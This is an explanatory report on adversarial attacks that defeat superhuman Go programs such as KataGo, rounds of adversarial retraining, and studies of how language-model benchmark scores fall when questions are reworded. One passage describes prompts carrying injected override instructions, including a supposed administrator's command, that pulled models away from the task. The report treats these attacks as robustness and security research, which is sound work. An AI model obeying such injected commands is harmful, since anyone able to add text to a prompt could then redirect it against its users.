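The most demanding test used five random games that KataGo had lost at one million visits. The team gave it one billion visits at its last chance to win, about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, and it still chose a losing move in all five positions. KataGo had lost those games by wide margins, from 97.5 to 189.5 points, according to *Game analysis*, another page of the team's records. Five positions, all from lost games, cannot show how often search fails, but they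 make it very unlikely that any practical amount of extra search would remove the weakness.

### Other Go programs

All this evidence concerns KataGo, so the weakness might be specific to that program. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary on two others, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training it further against either (zero-shot transfer). Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the point where KataGo becomes superhuman.

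The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* initially took these low rates as a sign that the problem was specific to KataGo. An author of the paper replied that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, within the world's top 250. A 17-kyu player should win essentially none. The author also reported that the adversary beat both programs with the cyclic attack, and the reader then withdrew the objection.

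The low rates don't establish how vulnerable Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are, because the adversary was simulating KataGo's replies throughout and the other programs kept making moves it had not predicted. The two programs might judge rings better than KataGo does, or the attack might be poorly suited to them. Wu's tests support the second explanation. He ran both programs, and a third called MiniGo, on positions containing rings, and reported that all three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo does.

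### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine, who is ranked 6 dan, won 14 of his 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS and that was the strongest bot available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A player who uses the attack also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Besides the nine-stone game, Pelrine also won when he gave the bot three and five handicap stones.

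The handicap games help rule out that Pelrine simply outplayed a badly configured bot, since ordinary skill would not normally overcome a nine-stone handicap. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement still had several holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

Pelrine used the same plan against other programs and settings. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits when it was running a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. His results are much better evidence about Leela Zero than the adversary's 6.1% win rate, because he could adapt to Leela Zero's replies.

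Pelrine won by carrying out a general plan, in different positions, against programs whose networks he could not query. His wins don't fit the possibility that the trained adversary was winning through one exact sequence of moves, or through a pattern of stones that confuses the network but means nothing to a person. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's page on the attack, records that he later learned a second strategy, the gift attack, from a different adversary and beat KataGo with that too.

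### What outsiders reproduced

Pelrine was a member of the team, so it matters whether anyone else could repeat the results. Wang and colleagues published their code and many game records, and their month on KGS let strangers test the adversary directly. People outside the team have since reproduced or reported the following:

- Wu confirmed both the pass attack and the cyclic attack, and many others in the computer Go community confirmed the cyclic one.
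- Bots on KGS lost to the adversary through the cyclic attack, while novice humans there beat it.
- Human players used the attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.
- Someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated the nine-stone win against several versions of KataGo, according to an author's comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.
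- A 5-kyu player, far below Pelrine's level, reported a successful attack, according to a member of a Go forum in RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

These reports vary in quality. People tend to post their successes, and the reports from individual players don't count failed attempts, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. At first, some of the evidence about the Chinese program Golaxy consisted only of test positions it misjudged, and a program may misjudge a position that no opponent can bring about in a real game. *Vision transformer*, a later page by the team, lists Golaxy among the programs on which the attack works. The paper's list of reproductions includes no independent run of the training itself, which would take more than 2,000 GPU-days.

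Wu had noticed the misjudgement earlier. In the thread that RobertJasiek started, he wrote that he had tested other programs in about 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues did not know of the problem when they trained their adversary, and nobody had yet shown that an opponent could exploit this weakness by steering game after game into it.

### A checklist for any claimed exploit

Most of these checks carry over to other games, and several to AI systems that don't play games at all.

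1. Record the victim's exact version, settings and rules, and confirm that it performs at its advertised level with them.
2. Report the number of attempts along with the success rate, and calculate a confidence interval.
3. Look for opponents who lose to the victim but beat the attacker. If there are none, the attacker may just be better.
4. Compare the attacker's computing costs with the victim's, both in training and in use.
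5. Remove any suspected quirk of the rules or scoring and repeat the attack, then repeat it on the unmodified system in case the fix created a new fault.
6. Try random and simple handwritten attacks. If they work equally well, the trained attack has found nothing special.
7. Give the victim more time or search, up to and beyond what anyone would use in practice.
8. Run the attack unchanged on other systems, and treat a low success rate there as inconclusive until someone has adapted it to them.
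9. Have a person carry out the attack without computer help, if it is simple enough to learn.
10. Publish the records and code, and ask outsiders to report their failures as well as their successes.

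## Why the weakness exists and why retraining has not removed it

KataGo can solve hard problems about whether a group lives or dies, yet it misjudges rings of stones that a beginner could save. In comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author, Wu, suggested that this results from a combination of how the network passes information across the board and how rarely large rings appear in its training games.

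### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's network is convolutional. It processes the board in layers, and in each layer every point combines information from the 3-by-3 square centred on it. Apart from some board-wide summaries, information from further away reaches a point only by moving one step per layer, over dozens of layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

A network built like this has an easy way to count a group's liberties, which is to pass running totals along the connected stones. Let l(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. The total that stone i passes to its neighbour j is

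m(i→j) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i), summed over i's other neighbours k in the same group

The count at stone i is then l(i) plus all the totals coming in. If the group branches like a tree and never closes on itself, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one route, and the count is right. (Two stones can share a liberty, which Wu's version handles with a separate penalty.)

In a ring, the totals keep going round. Take a ring of 24 stones with L liberties. After 24 steps, the clockwise total and the anticlockwise total have each gone right round, so the count at stone i is

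2L + l(i)

After 48 steps the count is 4L + l(i). A ring with 5 liberties left would seem to have at least 10, and then at least 20. A program that counted this way would rate its position as well ahead in any capturing race, with time to play elsewhere. The formulas simplify an idea Wu described in words. He did not extract the calculation from the network.

Programmers make the same mistake when they write a search through connected points and forget to record which points it has already visited. The search works on trees but fails when the points form a loop. Recording visited points takes extra memory, so a neural network would have to use more of its capacity to learn the correct method. Training pushes it to do so only if it loses games with the simpler method.

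Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. Large rings are so rare in ordinary play that Wu estimated the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. He said he was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the weakness, even if some details were wrong.

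### Evidence from altered positions

If the ring itself causes the error, breaking it should correct KataGo's judgement even when the rest of the position stays much the same. Wu reported that, in many positions, the misjudgement went away when he broke the ring but kept the stones inside it surrounded. It also made no consistent difference whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or were shared with the group inside.

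The essay's author doubted that liberty counting could be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his account, since KataGo handles interior liberties well until there is a large ring.

Wang and colleagues took two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, and compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26 in a few channels (separate sets of numbers, each covering the whole board). The team then compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions, and found that this training had changed the same channels in a similar way to breaking the ring.

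This suggests where the network starts to treat rings differently but doesn't establish what the channels compute. They might hold a liberty count, or some other estimate of the group's safety that also fails on rings.

The results of extra training support Wu's point about scarce data. In early 2023 he reported that a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play training games had been started from positions with rings already on the board. Within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions, and they were still improving. The network could learn at least some cases once it saw enough of them.

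### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutions are to blame, a different kind of network should be able to avoid the problem. Wu said he had no idea whether it would. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this with a vision transformer in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch draw on every other patch, so information about one side of a ring can reach the other side within a single layer. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, using a method similar to KataGo's.

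In the full version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimated the program's rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest human rating on record at the time was 3,877. The program also won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable. The team retrained the original cyclic adversary against it, and the new version won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits and found this easier than any of his attacks on the retrained KataGo networks.

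The transformer also made the error on a much smaller board. The team built an 11-by-11 position that contained a ring and in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

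Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows only that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, so convolutions might still make it worse. They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They mention that another group's hybrid of the two designs resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

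The experiment counts against the claim that passing information between neighbouring points causes the weakness, but part of Wu's explanation could still be right. Large rings may be just as rare in a transformer's self-play, so a transformer might also learn a way of judging groups that works on nearly every shape except a large ring.

The transformer had only 16 layers, and the team does not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They doubt that a few more layers would help, because the adversary also beat it on 13-by-13 boards, where distances are shorter. The attack took more compute in total than training the transformer, which took 563 GPU-days. The adversary took 409 GPU-days, on top of the 2,223 already spent on the version it started from.

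### Self-play as the remaining candidate

Go programs with different networks share the weakness, and they are all trained by self-play. Tseng and colleagues therefore call self-play a likely remaining candidate for the cause. If a program misjudges large rings as safe, its opponent in self-play makes the same mistake and is unlikely to attack them. The program then loses few games because of the error, so training does little to correct it.

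Another gap in the transformer's play fits this account. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won one of the three test games with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening that the transformer misplayed. Early versions of KataGo, a different kind of network also trained by self-play, had trouble with the same opening until the developers added positions from it to the training by hand. The transformer's training had no such additions.

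None of this proves that self-play is responsible. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. They did not run a direct test, which would be to train an equally strong Go program by another method and attack it in the same way. They suggest methods that might let a program find the cyclic attack during training and learn to defend against it without anyone pointing it out. One is training against a population of varied opponents. Another is DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play and has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go's.

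### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from handwritten positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The program plays both sides as usual, so it learns from games in which ring-shaped groups are captured. As Go players online found other versions of the attack, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

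By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped working, winning none of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. After that it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They found two attacks that worked, one of which didn't involve rings.

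In this gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The recapture is illegal under positional superko, a rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the position so that the delay lets it make a second eye and revive a dead group. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the team's game records, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the mistake was still harmless. At move 344 the same mistake revived one of the adversary's groups, and at move 366 a similar one on the other side of the board decided the game.

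KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack still won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is more search than this network needs to be superhuman. Its win rate dropped sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine used the gift attack to beat KataGo without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The other attack, a new version of the cyclic one, won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the extra training left fewer ways to attack the network, so the adversary had to use a narrower one.

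In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the new cyclic attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, then trained against the May 2024 network, learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The larger ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrower cyclic attack, but he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring.

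### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers add training positions only after someone has found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by repeatedly attacking and retraining the network themselves. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the network against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. These games made up 18% of the training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve the network's general strength. They then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it again.

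After nine rounds the network was still clearly superhuman, with an estimated rating of 5,017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the original network's. In each round, the network, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly by any normal standard.

With at least 16 visits, each network in the experiment could typically still beat all the earlier adversaries, because games from every previous round remained in its training data. But it had trouble with the next variation. A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that such a contest might instead repeat in cycles, with a network learning to defend against rings in the top left corner, then forgetting this while it learns about rings in the top right.

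All nine adversaries attacked rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and the last one favoured a small diamond of four stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against all of them by capturing the group inside before the ring is captured. The networks did not learn such a general defence. The final adversary, trained against the ninth network, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

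That adversary had been shaped by all nine rounds, which might have given it an advantage, so the team also trained two adversaries against only the final network. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. It learned to leave many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them immediately, then threaten the links in a long ring. In the sample game on the team's *Iterated adversarial training* page, KataGo connects its stones to protect these links when it should be capturing. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

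The other new adversary, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but this doesn't explain their wins, because they still won more than half their games with only 64 visits each.

The table collects the win rates Tseng and colleagues report for attacks on retrained KataGo networks. The cost column includes training any earlier adversary the attack started from.

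| KataGo network | Attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Attack's training cost, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 | Narrower cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
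| After nine rounds | Threatened links | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

### Why passing an old attack says little

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defences took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But each defence covers little beyond the attack it was trained on.

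The May 2024 KataGo network lost 75% of its games to the larger-ring attack at 4,096 visits. Training that attack took only 293 GPU-days, starting from an existing adversary. A tester whose standard test for new versions of KataGo included only the gift attack and the narrower cyclic attack might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, because the network would have lost 0% of games to one and 3% to the other.

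The low scores would have been accurate for those two attacks, but KataGo had trained on positions from both, so the test would have been contaminated. To measure how exploitable the new network is, the tester has to train an attacker against it, just as adaptive testers of language models choose new cases based on a model's earlier failures.

### Signs that attacks are getting harder

The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit at high visit counts. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 network even when KataGo used ten million visits. No attack on a retrained network has come close to that. At 65,536 visits, the highest published win rate against a retrained network is 56%, and the win rate of the attack on the May 2023 network fell to 17.5% at 100,000 visits.

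After nine rounds, search made the network particularly hard for new attacks to beat. The adversary that threatens links learned to beat the network at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. It needed slightly more than four times as much training to reach the same level at 1,024 visits, mostly because games take more compute to generate when the victim searches more. Its progress then stalled, as did the progress of the adversary that opens by passing.

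Wang and colleagues had already found that retraining their adversary took more computing for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. They thought it plausible that training KataGo much more in this way could eventually make it take too much computing to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. To achieve this, they want more efficient ways to generate attacks and training methods that generalise better from each one.

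The trend is uneven, though. The May 2024 network had received more training on ring positions than the December 2023 network, yet the best attack on it did better and needed less additional training. That attack was still improving when the team stopped training it, because games against a victim with more search had come to require too much compute.

A stalled attack isn't strong evidence of safety either. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a searching opponent. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games against an opponent using 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against one using more than 512. The two new adversaries had failed against the same network at high search, so they had missed a weakness that existed there.

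More search also helps less against the strongest attacks than against an ordinary opponent. Tseng and colleagues compared how much extra search each KataGo network needed to overcome the adversaries with how much it needed to overcome a copy of itself that had a fixed amount of search. The strongest adversaries took more search to overcome than the copy did.

### KataGo networks since May 2024

No published attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, and the last known tests used the May 2024 network. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because they would first have had to update their modified version of the program.

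KataGo has since added support for transformer networks. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that the new design alone will remove the weakness, but these networks may benefit from the ring positions that the developers have collected since 2022, which the experimental transformer was not trained on. How well they resist a new attack is unknown, and finding out would require training an adversary against them.

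## How far language-model scores fall when questions are reworded or altered

Finding a new weakness in KataGo takes an attacker hundreds of GPU-days of training. Testing a language model can take much less computation, because a researcher can alter the questions in an existing benchmark, run the model again and compare the two scores. These controlled changes are called perturbations, and they usually leave the correct answer the same. A model is brittle if it fails after a change that should not matter.

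It is not always clear which changes should not matter. If someone garbles half the words in a physics problem, the answer stays the same, but some students will now misread the question. Suppose a model's score falls by d points on the altered questions, and the score of competent people falls by h points on the same questions. The brittleness is then

d − h

because the remaining h points reflect extra difficulty that affects everyone. Researchers can measure d by running the model twice. Measuring h means recruiting people to take the altered test, and checking that the correct answer has not changed is no substitute for this.

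### Brittlebench

At Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 perturbations to the questions in several well-known benchmarks. The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word changes: typos, missing function words such as "of" and "to", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
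- Added text: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: different vocabulary, different sentence structure, or free rewording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases.

Most of the tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The models tested were two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Llama and Qwen families.

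Romanou and colleagues count a change to a question as preserving its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They checked the four riskiest word changes: typos, missing function words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and flagged only five as having lost crucial information, for example because a split had broken up "greater than". Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

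The altered questions keep the same answers but may be harder. The experts compared each one with the original, which the tested models never saw. The typos are also heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typos, and each character in a selected word then has a 50% chance of being changed. Romanou and colleagues report no human scores on the altered questions, so h is unknown for the word changes. For padding, h must be close to zero, because a few quotation marks around a question would hardly affect a human reader.

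The table shows how many percentage points five of the models lost, averaged over the six benchmarks. Each figure is for whichever perturbation in the group lowered that model's score the most.

| Model | Score on unaltered questions | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
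| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline result, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-scoring of the eight models, which lost 21.6 points when its prompts had quotation marks around them. This cut its score in half, to 21.9%, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, the quotation marks left the model with only 10.7%. A model that had merely stopped understanding the questions should still guess right more often than that, so some of the loss probably came from answers that the harness, the software that presents the questions and records the answers, could not read.

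The table also makes the typical drop look larger than it was, because it uses the worst perturbation in each group, which reflects bad luck as well as real weakness. Averaged over all 15 perturbations, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.7 points, GPT-5 lost 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.5. Some perturbations raised scores. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 1.5 points when its prompts had extra spaces at both ends.

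GPT-5's figures need particular caution because it ran with minimal reasoning. It scored lower than Qwen 3 32B even on unaltered questions, and Romanou and colleagues treat its results as a lower bound on its performance. Its losses also varied widely between benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered its scores by an average of 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4. The team ran each condition only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures for any of the models.

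### Changes in rank

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Any change in ranking counts, even a swap between two adjacent models, and some adjacent models had similar scores on the unaltered questions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 64.7%.

Rank correlation gives a better idea of how much the order changed. If d(i) is the number of places that model i moves, then for six models

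ρ = 1 − [Σ d(i)²] / 35

A correlation of 1 means the models' ranking did not change. The correlation falls to 0.94 when two neighbouring models swap places and to 0.66 when one model moves past three others. When the prompt contained no solved examples, typos produced an average correlation of 0.82, about the same as when one model moves past two others. Padding with line breaks produced the lowest average, 0.63. A score from a single wording is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between two models a point or two apart. Larger gaps are safer, though padding could reverse some of those too.

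### Code and step-by-step reasoning

Altering words in the questions cut scores to nearly zero on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short programs. Qwen 3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged words into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the programs would not run. A programmer would automatically correct the name, so this is clearly brittleness. But the logic of the programs was often sound, so the near-zero scores are a poor measure of whether the models could solve the problems.

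On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, padding the questions cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding, and it gained 11.8 points from added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal. These additions should not have raised its original score of 53.8% if that score had measured mathematical ability alone. A test's usual wording can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

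Romanou and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering. This raised its accuracy but made it only slightly less brittle. Word changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first. These losses are smaller than those in the table partly because the calculation pools all questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight, and leaves out answers the software could not read.

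### Separating difficulty from sensitivity to wording

A drop in the average score can understate how many answers changed. If a new wording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how consistently a model answers each question.

Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Ask every question in several wordings and record each result. The variance of all these results splits into two parts:

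Var(Y) = Var over questions [ mean of Y over wordings ] + mean over questions [ Var of Y over wordings ]

The first part is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, so it measures how difficult the questions are for that model. The second part is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness share is the second part divided by the total.

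Suppose four questions are each asked in four wordings. If a model answers a fraction p of a question's wordings correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p).

| Question | Correct answers out of 4 | p | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives 10 correct answers out of 16, a rate of 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234. The average variance within questions is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The brittleness share is therefore

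0.0625 / 0.234 ≈ 27%

and the other 73% comes from differences in difficulty between the questions. Question D adds nothing to the brittleness share, even though the model always gets it wrong, because the wording makes no difference to the result.

The brittleness share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. The share can be as high as half even when wording affects only a few questions. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The variance within questions averages 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so the brittleness share is 0.005 / 0.0099, or about 51%.

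Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so sensitivity to wording accounts for more of the remaining variation. This may help explain why both tests had brittleness shares above half.

The share also depends on which perturbations the team chose, since a harsher set would raise it. It is an upper limit on the effect of wording because the team ran each wording only once, so it includes any answers that would have changed if the model had seen the same wording again.

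### Mathematics problems since GSM-Symbolic

Much of the earlier debate about reworded questions concerned *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They filled in new names and numbers to produce 50 new versions of the 100-question set. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original. In a separate test, adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%.

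Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the drop in scores from the original to the new versions was statistically significant for nearly all the models. They compared the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original score also comes from a sample of questions, so it has its own uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main focus.

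The choice of test makes a large difference, as one of the results in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the benchmark, illustrates. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 86% on the original questions and averaged 82.6% on the new versions, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points between versions. If the original score is exact, the test statistic is

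(86 − 82.6) / (3.0 / √50) ≈ 8

which is overwhelming evidence of a drop. But the original is itself just one set of 100 questions. Its score is only (86 − 82.6) / 3.0 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the average for the new sets, and a result that high would be unremarkable.

Some drops remain in the same re-evaluation. Microsoft's small phi-2 model fell from 60% to 39.7%, a drop of six times its standard deviation. It may have memorised some of the original questions, or the new ones may have been harder. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder even when the reasoning is the same, so the two sets are equivalent only if the difficulty of the calculations is matched too.

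Nobody seems to have published a rerun of GSM-Symbolic on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which makes its own alterations to the same 100 original problems. It tests OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and phi4-mini.

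Golsefid used seven kinds of change, most of them at five levels of severity, which gave 4,473 questions. Five kinds should leave the answer and the task alone: paraphrase, noisy spelling, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, and extra background material. To give more weight to questions that had changed more, she calculated a stability score:

Stability = Σ c(i) · m(i) / Σ m(i)

Here c(i) is 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if not, and m(i) is the fraction of the text that changed.

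o4-mini lost almost nothing when the problems were altered. It scored 0.980 on unaltered problems, and its stability on the five kinds of change ranged from 0.965 to 0.990. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.943 on unaltered problems and between 0.917 and 0.947 on altered ones. The weaker models lost more. GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.893 to 0.648 when the problems included extra background, and phi4-mini fell from 0.723 to 0.472 when they had noisy spelling.

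Rewording grade-school problems hardly changes the stronger models' scores. Only an AI model checked that the altered questions kept their meaning. The lack of human checking matters little when a model's score barely falls, because faulty questions would normally have lowered it further.

### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

All four of Golsefid's models did badly on her other two kinds of change. In one, she left the problem unchanged but added instructions that conflicted with it. The mildest was a hint to use the wrong operation, and the most severe was a supposed administrator's command to override the task. She defined collapse as the first severity level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal score. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 2, phi4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at level 5.

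These questions are not equivalent to the originals, because a prompt that contains both a problem and an order to override it has no single obvious reading. The scoring counts only the original answer as correct, but a person who thought the command was genuine might obey it too. The drop shows that someone who can add text to a prompt may be able to change the answer, which is a security concern, but it does not show that the model's mathematics score was too high.

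The remaining kind of change made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to point out the problem. The models did this in 92% to 95% of cases when essential information was missing. When the premise was impossible, such as someone giving away 15 of her 12 eggs, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out in only 7% to 8% of cases. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The small phi4-mini pointed out the problem in 47% of cases.

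Golsefid told the models to return a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged them from objecting to impossible premises. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the same models objected to missing information under the same instruction. A model can calculate a number from an impossible premise but often cannot when a quantity is missing, so models may object only when they cannot finish the calculation.

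Noticing an impossible premise is a different ability from the one GSM8K measures, so a score of 98% does not show that a model understands the situations in the problems. Whether people do better is unknown. Golsefid did not test any, and a person told to work quickly and write down a number might also miss an impossible premise. A weakness of her scoring is that GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, judged whether the responses recognised the impossible premise.

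### Medical questions

Two studies from 2025 made larger claims about medical benchmarks, on which models had begun to score very highly. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of the questions, and the team tested six models on those.

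Every model's score fell. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and from 65 to 54, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, a drop of 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's drop was 8.8 percentage points, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.7 to 18.9 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, because the clinical reasoning stays the same. That seems too strong, because the altered version requires the test-taker to be confident that every specific option is wrong, rather than just recognise the best one. Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate next step, and once the best step is removed, the second best may look good enough.

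The clinician's check established that the new answer was correct, but not that the question was as easy as before. The team did not test people, so nobody knows how many points doctors would lose. The study also did not control for a tendency to avoid the new option, "None of the other answers". That option was correct in all 68 questions, so any such tendency would lower a model's score. Adding the same phrase as a wrong option to some other questions would have shown how much this affected the scores.

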